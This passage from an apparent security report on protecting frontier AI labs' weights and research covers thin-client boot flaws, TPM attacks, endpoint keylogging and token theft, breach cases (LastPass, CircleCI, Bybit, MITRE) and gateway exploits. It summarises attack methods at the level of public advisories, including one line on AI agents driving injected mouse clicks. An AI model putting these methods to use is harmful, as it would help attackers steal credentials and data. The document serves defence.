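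Parsons is the chief executive of Becrypt, which turned the project into a product called Paradox, though he notes that this implies no formal NCSC endorsement. His account is decent evidence that the design works in daily use, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand an attack by a state intelligence service. He expected few organisations to adopt the whole design everywhere, and thought it best suited to new installations and to people who already worked in online applications.

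The usual alternative to attestation is a health-check program on the laptop that reports whether the disk is encrypted and the patches are current. Parsons (2021) objects in *Zero Trust & Privileged Administrator Access* that an attacker with enough control of the laptop can make the program report anything. This objection seems right and is the best argument for attestation.

He goes too far, though, when he writes that a healthy result indicates that no malware is present. Attestation shows which files the device loaded. If a malicious page later exploits a flaw in an approved browser, the malware may exist only in memory, and the measurements will still match.

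Attackers can also target the TPM physically. On many machines the TPM is a separate chip, and an attacker who opens the case can read the signals between it and the processor. On others it is a program that runs inside the processor. Researchers extracted everything stored in one such TPM on AMD processors with two or three hours of physical access. birb007 (2024) argues that people often overlook physical attacks on the TPM, even though these attacks undermine its purpose.

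### Flaws in the start-up chain

The best-known failure is CVE-2025-47827, a flaw in version 10 of IGEL OS, a thin-client operating system. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) The finder's report, *CVE-2025-47827*, describes how an attacker can start the machine with a small loader signed by Microsoft. This loader starts IGEL's boot loader and kernel, both signed by IGEL. The kernel should then verify the system image, but its check is faulty, so it accepts an image that the attacker made.

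Most PCs accept that Microsoft-signed loader, so an attacker can bring IGEL's files on a USB stick and use them on a machine that has never run IGEL OS. For this reason, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists many versions of Windows as affected in *CVE-2025-47827* (2025). On 14 October 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with it, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-47827* (2025). Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101463* (2025) reports that the attacks were on Windows users, so they are not evidence that anyone has attacked thin clients this way.

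INCIBE rates the flaw's severity at 4.6 on the industry's ten-point scale, largely because the attacker must have the machine in hand. That requirement offers little protection to a lab whose staff cross borders with their machines, and it also lowers the scores of most of the flaws described below. A device that accepts only its owner's signing keys would reject the Microsoft-signed loader. Some versions of Becrypt's current system require hardware that supports such keys (Becrypt, 2026).

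HP's ThinPro thin clients encrypt their drives and have the TPM release the key only if certain registers hold the expected values. Darren McDonald, a security researcher, found that those registers covered the firmware and the boot loader but not the kernel or the start-up scripts loaded with it. He removed the drive from a second-hand machine, edited the script that unlocks the drive, and put it back. At the next start, the TPM still released the key, the script saved a copy for him, and the machine started normally.

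The drive held certificates, stored credentials and password hashes, according to CyberInsider's *Unpatched HP ThinPro flaw allows bypass of disk encryption protections* (2026). Someone who can edit that script could presumably also make it install a keystroke recorder, which would be worse for a lab than losing the drive's contents. The mistake is common. Security Innovation demonstrated much the same attack on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and noted that several online guides recommend similar settings.

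The BIOS password on Dell's Wyse 5070 thin client is supposed to stop strangers from changing firmware settings, including Secure Boot. Blackie and McDonald (2026), in *Dell BIOS Passwords*, read the password from the firmware chip with a clip and an inexpensive flash programmer. Dell's firmware padded each password with zeros to 32 bytes and scrambled it with a 20-byte key. Scrambling a zero yields the key byte, so the padding after a password of 12 characters or fewer reveals the whole key.

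Password recovery from the Wyse 5070 was less accurate because some of the stored bits were altered, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Their tool got seven of eight characters right in one test and eight of ten in another, which leaves little to guess. Many organisations use one BIOS password for all their machines, so a password recovered from one discarded thin client might unlock the rest.

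Dell's current system, ThinOS 10, has also had trouble with disk encryption. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56087* (2026) describes a flaw that could expose the encrypted data to someone with physical access. According to zkSecurity's summary of related research, ThinOS left its disk key exposed in the TPM's storage, and researchers then got past the fix.

### Slow updates and attacks over the network

In 2020 the security company CyberMDX reported two flaws in ThinOS 8.6 and earlier, both of which Dell gave the maximum severity score of 10. The devices fetched their firmware and settings from a file server that required no password, according to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Flaws — CVSS Score 10 — Affect Dell Wyse Thin Client Devices*. Anyone on the network who could change those files could change how the thin clients behaved. Statelessness doesn't help here, because a device that fetches its settings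 every morning will keep fetching the attacker's version.

In 2026, Dell fixed 54 flaws in ThinOS 10 at once, including one with a severity score of 9.8 that let an attacker run commands over the network without logging in, according to Security NEXT's *Dellのシンクライアント向けOSに複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026). Dell released the corrected version on 31 August and published the details on 9 September. One of the flaws, which let the device download code without checking it, had no known attacks by 25 October, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-81052* (2026).

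Of the 54 flaws, 47 were in components that Dell had taken from other suppliers. This is typical, and it explains much of the delay in updates. A thin client is usually a small Linux computer with a browser and several companies' viewers on it, and its maker has to collect all the suppliers' fixes, test them and issue a new image. Dell's *DSA-2026-056* (2026) covers three flaws with 2024 catalogue numbers in the viewer for Amazon's virtual desktops. HP had not released a fix for ThinPro when McDonald published his findings on 8 August 2026, nearly six months after he reported them.

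IGEL's *Security & Safety* gives an idea of the workload that security notices create. Nine of the 17 notices numbered 8 to 24 in 2026 concern the Chromium and Firefox browsers. A lab that needs only pixel streaming could avoid many of those nine by not installing a browser.

### One server that controls every device

An organisation with hundreds of thin clients runs a management server that sends them their settings, certificates and updates. This server is far more useful to an attacker than any single device. If the devices accept only images signed by the manufacturer, an attacker who takes over the server can't simply replace their software. Control of the settings may still be enough, because the attacker could point the devices at a false broker or turn on the feature that lets support staff watch a user's screen.

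These servers have had serious flaws of their own. Dell's *DSA-2026-225* (2026) describes one in Wyse Management Suite, which controls its thin clients, that let a remote attacker run code on the server. Dell describes the attacker as having a low-level account, but the flaw's severity score of 9.8 assumes no account. Earlier that year, PT SWARM's *Business, logic, and chains* showed how to combine several flaws that looked minor individually to take over the same product without logging in. Dell scored the two main ones 8.8 and 7.2, so an administrator who patched only flaws scored above 9 would have remained vulnerable to the attack.

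IGEL's management server has had similar problems. A mistake in how it checked logins let an unauthenticated user send commands to devices, according to IGEL's *ISN 2019-02* (2019). IGEL's *ISN 2026-09* (2026) reports that the server also gave out several files without a login.

A lab can reduce this risk by keeping the management server off the internet and away from the network that holds its code. Becrypt suggests passing management traffic through a gateway that inspects it, which is easier for a thin client than for a full desktop because the messages are simpler. A lab could also require two administrators to approve any change that affects every device.

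### What a restart removes

A restart clears the session's data and any malware that lived only in memory. Malware also can't use most of its normal hiding places, because an attacker can't add a program to a read-only image or leave one in a user's folder. It could still survive in the firmware, the stored settings or an unprotected start-up script like HP's. Someone who only puts the device to sleep may go weeks without clearing anything, so a lab would do well to force a restart every night.

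Until then, an attacker who controls the device can use the live session as they could on an infected laptop. Attestation also does not detect hardware around the device, such as a recorder hidden in the keyboard cable or a camera pointed at the screen. In some settings, the display connection needs protection too. The NCSC developed a device called SilentGlass to guard it, and a British company now sells the device worldwide, according to ADS's *Cyber security tech licensed by UK Government for global markets*.

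Tampering is easier to deal with when the device holds nothing its owner needs. If border officers take a researcher's ordinary laptop out of sight, the lab must either trust it again or lose whatever work was on it. If they take a thin client, the lab can revoke its certificate, throw the device away and issue another, and the researcher can resume work in the same remote workspace that day.

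## When the laptop is infected: keylogging, token theft and screen capture

A malware infection usually goes unnoticed, so the lab does not know to replace the laptop, as it could after border officers had handled it. A researcher opens an attachment or runs a project that a stranger recommended, and the laptop keeps working normally. An attacker may then be able to watch and use every remote session the researcher opens, even on a virtual desktop that never puts a file on the laptop.

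### Browsing up and browsing down

The NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* (2019) lists browse-up first among six design mistakes. That entry is mainly about administrators, who configure and repair an organisation's systems. Many of them connect through a jump box, or bastion host, a server between their laptops and the systems they manage. In a lab, a remote workspace has much the same position, between the researcher's laptop and the cluster.

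According to the NCSC, a jump box lets an organisation record what administrators do there and expose only one protocol to the outside. But the NCSC's paper says a jump box cannot make it safe to connect from an untrusted device, although people often believe it can. If the laptop is infected, the attacker may already have the administrator's login details. If logging in also takes a second factor, such as a code from a phone, the malware can wait until the administrator has entered it and then add commands to the open session. Criminals hijack online banking sessions in the same way. The commands come from the administrator's laptop, in a session the administrator opened, so the jump box has no good basis for refusing them.

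The paper treats any device that browses the web or reads external email as untrusted, which would include nearly every researcher's laptop. Most researchers are not administrators, but the argument still applies to anyone who can change training code or start jobs that load the weights.

The alternative is browse-down, in which the user's device is the most trusted part of the system and risky tasks are isolated from it. An administrator works on a clean laptop and opens email and websites in a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one) or on a separate remote machine. If a malicious page takes over that browser, the malware has to escape the virtual machine or get back through the remote connection before it can reach the administrator's other work.

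Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* reaches the same conclusion from the clean source principle, which requires anything that controls a system to be at least as trustworthy as that system. In a lab, the laptop controls the session, the session controls the workspace, and the workspace may be able to start a job that reads the weights. The laptop would therefore have to be as secure as the weights are meant to be.

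Microsoft makes an exception for personal devices used for ordinary business, where there is less to lose, but not for sensitive roles. It also cites its experience investigating incidents to reject some vendors' claims that their access-management products make up for a weak device. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this position because it sells tools for securing devices, but the NCSC takes the same position and sells no such tools.

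A machine built on this principle is called a privileged access workstation. It has no email or general web browsing, runs only approved programs, and blocks every web address not on an approved list, according to Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story*. Its users need a second account and a second workstation for everything else, which Microsoft admits is inconvenient. For general developers, Microsoft suggests the least restrictive of its three device profiles, which lets them run any program and visit any website. That may be reasonable at most companies, but some general developers at a frontier lab can read its most valuable code.

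One laptop can serve as both the privileged and the everyday workstation if the everyday system runs as a virtual machine inside the privileged one. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* advises this order because malware in an outer system can reach whatever runs inside it. Microsoft has used this arrangement for its own administrators, according to its *Protecting high-risk environments with secure admin workstations*. Viewing a hardened virtual desktop from an everyday laptop reverses the order, making the everyday system the outer one, although a network separates the two.

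Few organisations give everyone such a machine. The *Privileged users security policy* of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions requires one only for its two highest tiers of work, in which a compromise could affect the whole organisation or its critical systems. A lab could reserve these machines for the people who can reach the weights or change the code that protects them. The British government standard *Privileged User Access* still covers the idea, listing browse-down designs and AI systems among the subjects of its May 2026 revision.

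*Secure your development environment* suggests that developers work from a locked-down system and browse down into a more flexible one, either a local virtual machine or a remote environment. This protects the laptop and the company's email from a bad software package. Browse-down is harder to apply to research code because the flexible environment also holds the code that the lab wants to protect. The lab therefore has to defend that environment separately.

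### What malware on the endpoint can do

A keylogger records what the user types. Keystrokes pass through the laptop's operating system before the remote-desktop program encrypts and sends them, so encrypting the connection doesn't protect them. The recording includes passwords, code, chat messages and prompts to AI assistants. Those prompts can reveal algorithmic insights, for example when a researcher explains a planned experiment to an assistant.

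Token theft lets an attacker use the victim's session from another machine. Malware running under the user's account can often copy the browser's login cookie, which the attacker can then load into another browser. Command-line tools for cloud services often keep similar tokens in ordinary files. Attackers can also steal tokens from the memory of a vulnerable gateway, without compromising a laptop.

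Malware can also take a screenshot every few seconds, which gives the attacker whatever the researcher looks at but nothing else.

Finally, malware can inject keystrokes and mouse movements that the user never made. On a virtual desktop, the researcher might see the pointer move, so a careful attacker would wait until the researcher is away. Until recently, an attacker also had to watch the screen to know where to click, but AI agents can now do that. An attack through a remote IDE is harder to notice, because malware can often use the saved login to open a second terminal that never appears on the screen.

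| Attack | Pixel streaming to a laptop | Remote IDE on a laptop | Zero client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording keys | Works fully | Works fully | No easy place for a recording program; a recorder in the keyboard cable still works |
| Copying tokens | Gets the gateway login; cloud and repository tokens can stay in the workspace | Gets the gateway login and SSH keys, and often cloud and repository tokens | Needs a flaw in the firmware; the token normally disappears at power-off |
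| Capturing the screen | Gets pictures of what the researcher views | Hardly needed, since the malware can read the text and request other files | Needs a firmware flaw, a camera or a device on the display cable |
| Injecting input | Works, but the user may see it | Works, often invisibly | Needs a firmware flaw or a device that poses as a keyboard |

Pixel streaming makes an infected laptop less useful to an attacker but doesn't make it safe. The attacker has to work through the screen, which is slower and easier to notice. A zero client makes a bigger difference, mostly because it can't run email attachments.

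### LastPass and the home computer

LastPass makes a password manager, which keeps a user's passwords in an encrypted vault behind one master password. In 2022 an attacker copied the company's backup database after breaking into two employees' computers. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), found that the attacker started with a corporate laptop in Europe and used it to enter the development environment. The attacker took encrypted company credentials there, but the decryption keys were in the vaults of four senior employees.

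*LastPass breach update* (2023) describes the four as DevOps engineers, who run the servers and tools that software depends on. The attacker picked one who logged in to the corporate vault from a home computer. According to RAND, that computer had a media program with a flaw that had had a fix available for more than two years. The attacker used the flaw to install a keylogger, which recorded the engineer's master password.

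LastPass had protected the vault with a second factor. According to the company, as quoted by Computer Weekly, the keylogger captured the password after the engineer had passed that check. The ICO adds that the attacker bypassed the check with a trusted-device cookie, which a site sets so that users don't have to enter a code every time they log in on the same computer. The engineer had also linked a personal vault to the business one, so the same master password opened both. The business vault held an access key for Amazon's cloud storage and the key to decrypt the backups.

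The attacker was active in the cloud storage from 12 August to 26 October 2022, according to a LastPass statement quoted by MakeUseOf. Amazon's automatic alerts eventually exposed the activity. The attacker took personal data on 1,631,410 British customers, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025). The ICO fined the company £1,228,283 but found no evidence that the attacker had decrypted customers' passwords.

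The regulator blamed LastPass for letting employees open their business vaults on personal devices and link them to their personal vaults. LastPass did not finish giving company-owned mobile devices to all its staff until the end of 2024.

Moving the vault into a virtual desktop would have helped only a little if the engineer had still connected from the same home computer. The keylogger would have recorded that login too, although the attacker might then have had to work through a live session that LastPass could monitor. Making the Amazon keys work only from the company's own machines would have helped more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' rule against personal devices, which applies at ISL3 even to remote desktops, would have kept the home computer out entirely.

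### CircleCI and the stolen cookie

CircleCI automatically builds and tests other companies' software, and it stores many of those companies' passwords and keys to do so. Its chief technology officer, Rob Zuber, published the company's incident report on 13 January 2023. Malware had infected an engineer's work laptop on 16 December 2022, and CircleCI's antivirus software did not detect it.

The malware stole the cookie for a login session the engineer had already confirmed with a second factor. The attacker used the cookie from another location to impersonate the engineer, whose regular duties included generating access tokens for production systems. Using such tokens, the attacker explored the systems on 19 December and copied customers' stored secrets on 22 December. The data was encrypted, but the attacker had also extracted encryption keys from a running program.

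The theft from CircleCI came six days after the laptop was infected. The first useful warning came a week later, on 29 December, when a customer reported suspicious activity. CircleCI then began investigating, and on 4 January it told all customers to replace their secrets.

A company laptop and two-factor login did not prevent this theft, and the number of files on the laptop made no difference. A browser-based IDE would have left a similar cookie on the machine. A laptop that was harder to infect or a cookie that didn't work on other machines might have prevented the theft.

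### Safe{Wallet} and the Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea five days later. Bybit's staff approved large transfers through a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}, so the thieves did not need to break into Bybit's own systems.

Safe published the findings of its investigation with the security company Mandiant on 6 March 2025. On 4 February, one of Safe's developers ran a software project presented as a stock-investment simulator, which infected the developer's Mac. The developer was one of the few people with the access needed to change Safe's systems. By the next day, the attackers were using the developer's session tokens to work inside Safe's Amazon cloud account.

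Safe required a new second-factor check every 12 hours. The attackers tried and failed to register their own second-factor device, so they relied on sessions the developer had opened and worked during the developer's hours. They explored the account for nearly two weeks. On 19 February they altered the web page's code. Two days later, Bybit's staff used the page to approve what looked like a routine transfer, but the altered code had given them a different transaction to sign. The attackers removed their code about two minutes after the theft, which came 17 days after they had infected the Mac.

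Of the three cases, this is the closest to what a frontier lab should expect, because a state was behind it and the attackers chose a developer for that person's access and had no use for the files on the laptop. A similar session at a lab might let an attacker change training code or start a job that copies data elsewhere. The case is imperfect evidence about the theft of secrets, since the attackers wanted money and taking it exposed them, while spies who only wanted to read could have stayed longer.

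None of the three companies caught the malware on the employee's machine before the attackers got what they wanted. They learned of the attacks from a cloud provider's alerts, a customer and the missing money. For weights at level 4, RAND recommends continually searching every device that has access for signs of compromise. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add occasional deep inspections starting at ISL3, including taking some devices apart to look for keyloggers and hidden radios.

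### The wrong person at a trusted laptop

Sometimes a company gives an uninfected laptop to an impostor. North Korea has IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, partly to earn money for the government. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper plugs it in beside many others. The US Department of Justice described the method in June 2025, when it announced charges over a scheme that had placed workers at more than 100 American companies.

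Some of the helpers attached keyboard-video-mouse (KVM) devices to the laptops. A KVM device captures the laptop's display output and acts as a keyboard and mouse through a USB port. If it also connects to the internet, someone abroad can use the laptop as though sitting in front of it, without installing a remote-access program that the employer's security software could detect.

Besides collecting a salary, one worker in the same scheme gained access to export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, according to the department. Such schemes can involve many laptops. Christina Chapman, who hosted them at her home in Arizona, was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison for her part in a scheme that reached 309 American companies.

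Remote attestation can't detect this, because the laptop does belong to the company and is running approved software. A zero client would have the same weakness, since it also has a display output and accepts a keyboard. If the login requires someone to touch a security key, the helper can presumably do that. A lab could limit which USB devices the laptop accepts, but a KVM device can imitate an ordinary keyboard.

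Checks on the person are more promising. A lab could meet new staff in person before giving them a laptop, and ask them to log in from an office now and then. RAND's ISL4 rule, which limits remote access to approved offices, would end this scheme but would not stop a real employee working for a foreign state.

### Hardware keys and repeated checks

A hardware security key is a small device that proves the user's identity with a signature, usually after a touch. The signature covers the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake login page is useless on the real site. A keylogger gets nothing it can replay. But the key protects only the login, and CircleCI's attacker stole the cookie that the site issued afterwards.

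From level 2 for weights, RAND therefore requires staff to use a hardware key either for every sensitive interaction, such as direct access to the weights, or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. Safe's limit was 12 hours. Under RAND's rule, a copied token would usually no longer give access to anything important.

Malware that stays on the laptop is harder to stop, because it can wait for the researcher to touch the security key and then send its own request within the same minute. Requiring a touch for every interaction prevents this, but malware may still be able to swap one request for another, because most keys have no screen to show what the user is approving. Bybit's signers had this problem even with hardware devices that had screens, because the devices did not show the transaction in a form the signers could easily check.

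The rule also does little to protect insights. A researcher can't touch a key for every screen of code, and malware that only takes screenshots makes no request that would require a touch.

Requiring a second person's approval helps against an attacker who controls one laptop. At level 3, RAND requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code and allows no one to bypass the check by editing files directly. The Safe case shows why direct edits matter, because the attackers changed the web page where it was stored in the cloud. Level 4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code through which people use the weights, so that someone who controls several employees' laptops can't propose and approve a change overnight. These rules don't stop an attacker who only wants to read the code.

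### Cookies that work on only one device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a web technology that Google developed, addresses the kind of theft that CircleCI suffered. When the user logs in, the browser creates a private key, normally in the laptop's security chip, and gives the website the matching public key. The site issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. To renew it, the browser must sign a new challenge with the private key. A copied cookie soon expires, and the thief can't renew it without the chip.

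Google opened a test version to business customers in July 2025 and released the feature to Chrome users on Windows in April 2026. Each website has to add support on its own servers, so a lab needs to check that its login provider and gateway support the feature, as well as its browsers. Microsoft's related feature, token protection, began with Windows programs, including the Azure Virtual Desktop client, rather than browsers.

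DBSC would probably have made the CircleCI theft harder, because the attacker would have had to keep working through the engineer's laptop. It would not have protected the tokens taken from Safe's developer if they belonged to command-line tools rather than a browser, as is common. It also doesn't stop malware from using the session on the laptop, because the browser keeps renewing the cookie for whoever controls the machine. DBSC may therefore be only a modest obstacle to a state service that already has access to the laptop, though it does limit the attacker to the hours when the laptop is on.

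### Blocking screenshots

Several virtual-desktop products can have the endpoint's operating system leave their window out of screenshots. Azure Virtual Desktop has such a setting, and Citrix sells one that is also meant to block keyloggers. A program that takes a screenshot then captures a black rectangle in place of the remote desktop. Colleagues in a video meeting see the same rectangle if a researcher shares their screen to show them a graph.

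This stops ordinary screenshot tools and a good deal of simple malware. But it relies on the laptop's operating system, so malware with deep enough control of that system can switch the protection off or read the picture from memory. In its documentation for the underlying Windows feature, Microsoft says that it does not guarantee protection. A phone camera or a KVM device bypasses it. A lab should probably still turn it on, since it disrupts little apart from those meetings, but it is not a good reason to trust a laptop that may be infected.

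### A separate device for email and the web

Keeping email and general browsing off the device that opens sensitive sessions removes the most common ways to infect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask labs to separate the browser used for insights from general browsing from ISL3 onward, and accept a separate browser profile, a virtual machine or a dedicated device. These options differ greatly in strength. Malware that escapes from one browser profile into the user's account can usually read the other profile too, but it can reach another physical laptop only through a network connection, a shared account or a person who carries a file across.

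Under the same level of the framework, researchers should download unfamiliar code only in an environment separate from the one that holds insights. Safe's developer ran the fake stock simulator on the same Mac that held the cloud session, so following this rule would have stopped the attack at its first step.

Researchers given two laptops may not keep them separate. They read papers, look up error messages and try other people's code all day, and often want to copy a few lines from one laptop to the other. Microsoft warns that overly strict security pushes users outside the approved routes. If researchers have no easy way to move text between the laptops, they may start emailing snippets to themselves, which puts code back on the laptop the lab trusts less.

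A zero client with two virtual desktops, one for email and the web and one for code, might be easier to use, because the researcher needs only one keyboard and screen. The desktops also have to be separate on the server, with no shared files or logins. If the lab uses a single virtual desktop for all three, a malicious attachment will run beside the repository, even if the zero client itself is clean. With two desktops, the one for code still needs software packages from outside, and a poisoned package like those in the TanStack attack would arrive through an approved route.

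## Attacks on remote-access gateways

Everyone who uses a lab's virtual desktops from outside connects through the remote-access gateway, however carefully the lab separates those desktops. The laptop or thin client opens an encrypted connection to the gateway's public address. The gateway sends the user to the lab's login provider, which checks the password and security key and returns a signed confirmation. The gateway then issues a session token, finds the user's remote workspace, and relays traffic in both directions until the user logs out.

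Some gateways carry only one kind of session, such as a virtual desktop. Others provide a virtual private network (VPN), which connects the laptop to the internal network almost as if it were plugged in at the office. Citrix NetScaler and Ivanti Connect Secure (formerly Pulse Connect Secure) can do both, and both appear repeatedly in the public record of state attacks. They usually run as appliances, closed systems whose owners can change the settings but can't install other software.

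### Why one flaw is worth so much

A gateway has to process data from anyone who connects, because it can't verify their identity until it has handled at least part of the login. Anyone on the internet can try to exploit a flaw in that part of its code. Malware on a laptop gives an attacker one researcher's session, but the gateway holds the session tokens of everyone connected. It often also handles their passwords, and it may store the credentials it uses to look up accounts in the company directory.

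*US, Australia warn of latest Citrix vulnerability after NetScaler advisory* (Greig, 2026) quotes Google's investigators, who say gateways also attract attackers because endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools can't reach them. These tools watch a computer for signs of intrusion. A lab that searches every laptop daily may be able to examine its gateway only with the tools the maker supplies.

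Palo Alto Networks found more than 50,000 NetScaler devices exposed to the internet in September 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Citrix patches actively exploited NetScaler zero-days after a weekend of unofficial warnings*). By then, CISA had added 26 Citrix flaws since late 2021 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A lab with a NetScaler should therefore expect several emergencies a year. The count doesn't prove that Citrix writes worse code than its competitors, because popular products attract more attackers and more researchers.

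### Leaked memory and remote code execution

Some flaws make the gateway return part of its memory to an attacker who has not logged in. That memory may contain a user's session token, which the attacker can use to take over the user's session.

The best-known case is CitrixBleed (CVE-2023-4966), which Citrix patched on 10 October 2023, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group. Mandiant traced attacks using the flaw back to late August. Installing the patch stopped the leak but left stolen tokens valid, so customers also had to end every open session. Affiliates of the ransomware gang LockBit used CitrixBleed against Boeing and the Chinese bank ICBC, according to the security blog gottlabs (2026).

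A similar flaw, CVE-2025-5777, followed in 2025, and Hive Pro (2025) identifies it as CitrixBleed 2. On 23 March 2026 Citrix disclosed another, CVE-2026-3055, which gottlabs counts as the third critical leak in NetScaler's login functions in about thirty months. Device-bound tokens, the defence against stolen browser cookies, should help here too if the gateway supports them.

Remote code execution is worse because it lets the attacker run commands on the gateway. The attacker can then record passwords as people log in, change the login check, or connect to machines on the internal network. To keep access, attackers often leave a web shell, a small hidden web page that runs the commands they send it. Device-bound tokens offer little protection here because the attacker controls the machine that checks them.

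A maker's first description of a flaw can understate the danger. Citrix patched a NetScaler flaw on 30 June 2026 and described its effects as denial of service (crashing a machine so that nobody can use it) and other unintended behaviour. According to Field Effect, the security company watchTowr later used the flaw in a laboratory test to run code without logging in. Ivanti similarly misjudged a flaw in 2025. A lab that postpones gateway patches because a flaw is described as only causing crashes is relying on an assessment that makers have repeatedly got wrong.

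### State campaigns from 2021 to 2025

Mandiant, then part of FireEye, reported on 20 April 2021 that several groups had been breaking into defence, government and financial organisations through Pulse Secure gateways. One group, which Mandiant called UNC2630 and suspected of working for the Chinese government, had targeted American defence companies since August 2020. It altered the gateways' login code to record passwords and, in some versions, to let the attackers skip the second factor. Some of the malware survived software updates. The attackers used older flaws as well as a new one, CVE-2021-22893, which was patched on 3 May.

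On 13 December 2022 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on detecting a group it called APT5, and also called UNC2630, on Citrix gateways. The same day, Citrix released a fix for CVE-2022-27518, a flaw that allowed remote code execution on gateways that used SAML, the login standard that many companies use for single sign-on.

On 10 January 2024, the security company Volexity announced that a suspected Chinese group had been exploiting two previously unknown flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure together, CVE-2023-46805 and CVE-2024-21887, since early December. By 15 January, Volexity had found more than 1,700 compromised devices worldwide. Ivanti released its first fixes on 31 January, the same day CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the product by the end of 2 February.

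Attackers also got into CISA through Ivanti products, and the agency took two of its systems offline. CISA and its partner agencies later warned that Ivanti's tool for checking a gateway's integrity could miss an intrusion. In laboratory tests, they found that an attacker might keep control of a gateway despite a factory reset. Following Ivanti's clean-up instructions therefore doesn't guarantee that a gateway is clean, and replacing it may be cheaper for a lab.

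In 2025, Mandiant tied two further campaigns to suspected Chinese spies. The first used CVE-2025-0282 from mid-December 2024, about three weeks before Ivanti disclosed and fixed it. The second used CVE-2025-22457, which Ivanti had fixed in February 2025 as an ordinary bug, thinking nobody could use it to run code. Mandiant thought the attackers had probably studied the February update and worked out how to run code with the flaw. They were using it by mid-March against customers who hadn't updated.

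Ivanti's best-known security emergency of early 2026 was in Endpoint Manager Mobile, a server that manages staff phones, rather than in its gateway. But that server is also reachable from the internet and controls many devices, so moving it inside the network is worth as much effort as patching the gateway.

### From MITRE's gateway to its virtual machines

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published an unusually detailed account of what one attacker did after getting past an Ivanti gateway. The attack hit NERVE, a network MITRE uses for research, development and prototyping, so the target was fairly similar to a frontier lab's research systems. MITRE blamed a foreign state, and the evidence it found matched UNC5221, a group that Mandiant suspects of spying for China.

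The attackers put a web shell on the gateway on 31 December 2023, ten days before the two Ivanti flaws became public. They got around MITRE's multi-factor login by hijacking sessions. On 4 January they used the gateway to contact vCenter, the VMware program that manages virtual machines, and several of the servers running those machines. They also used stolen credentials to log in to staff accounts over remote desktop, and read bookmarks and shared files to learn the network's layout.

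By 5 January the attackers were controlling virtual machines through a compromised administrator account. Two days later they installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and another web shell. They also used a built-in VMware account to create their own virtual machines directly on the servers, so the machines did not appear in the list that administrators normally see in vCenter.

When the flaws became public, MITRE followed the advice from Ivanti and the government to upgrade, replace and harden the gateway. It thought this was enough, but had not noticed that the attackers had already moved from the gateway to the VMware servers. The attackers sent data out through another web shell on 19 January. From mid-February to mid-March, they tried and failed to move from NERVE to other MITRE systems, including the corporate network. MITRE detected the intrusion in April, more than three months after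 it began.

Endpoint protections could not have stopped this attack, because the attackers went from the gateway to the systems that ran the virtual machines. They could have taken the same route even if all of MITRE's researchers had used zero clients. Someone who controls those systems can copy a virtual machine's disk or memory without logging in to it. For a lab with remote workspaces, isolating the machines behind the gateway may therefore matter more than the choice of gateway.

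Google Cloud reported that in September 2025 Mandiant found attackers elsewhere replacing old copies of the BRICKSTORM backdoor with newer malware built to be harder to analyse. The group responsible overlaps with UNC5221 and often enters through gateways, though Mandiant did not confirm how it got in in this case.

### The NetScaler campaign of September 2026

Arghire's *Critical NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers had been using a login bypass in NetScaler since at least 3 September 2026. In *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026), Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA) told organisations to patch the bypass immediately. Customers who did so were still exposed to two other flaws that Citrix had not yet announced.

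*Citrix Patches Critical Zero Days Under Active Exploitation* (Muncaster, 2026) describes two flaws in Citrix NetScaler, each scored 9.5 out of 10 for severity. CVE-2026-88771 let an attacker run commands on any NetScaler gateway with default settings, without logging in. CVE-2026-88772 also allowed remote code execution, but only when a certain encryption protocol was enabled, as it is by default for VPN services. Google Cloud's *Defending Against Active Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler ADC and Gateway Appliances* (2026) reports that the second flaw was found in use in late September and had been exploited since at least the start of the month.

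On Saturday 26 September, several private security companies urged customers to take their Citrix NetScaler gateways offline, without giving any evidence of a flaw, as Greig reports in *US, UK warn of exploited Citrix NetScaler zero-day bugs* (2026). Citrix confirmed the attacks and released patches on Sunday, nearly two days after rumours first reached customers, according to Kapko. By then someone had published working attack code for CVE-2026-88771.

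Government agencies were among those privately urging security teams to disable their systems at once, according to Jones's *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler* (2026). CISA's public order gave federal agencies until 30 September to patch and told them to look for signs of intrusion, but did not tell them to disconnect. A lab needs to decide beforehand who may shut off its gateway in response to a rumour, because shutting it off stops all remote work.

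Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, attributed the first attacks through CVE-2026-88772 to "advanced and suspected state-sponsored threat actors", but named no country. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)* that Mandiant and Google knew of dozens of affected organisations in North America and Europe, in fields such as government, finance, telecommunications and law. The attackers disguised some of their web shells as requests for images, and used a tunnelling tool to pass traffic through the gateway into victims' internal networks. That behaviour fits espionage, but there is much less public evidence so far about what the attackers took than about how they got in.

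Jones's *Citrix NetScaler exploitation began days before public notification* (2026) warns customers to check for signs of compromise before they patch a gateway, because the update may not clean a system that is already infected. MITRE had learned much the same about patching in 2024.

On Friday 2 October, customers began reporting that fully patched gateways were crashing. Citrix traced the crashes to another flaw, CVE-2026-88779, and released a fix over the weekend. Coker (2026), in *Citrix NetScaler Targeted Via New Zero Day*, explains that the flaw affects only gateways set up to use SAML. CISA gave agencies until 7 October to deal with it.

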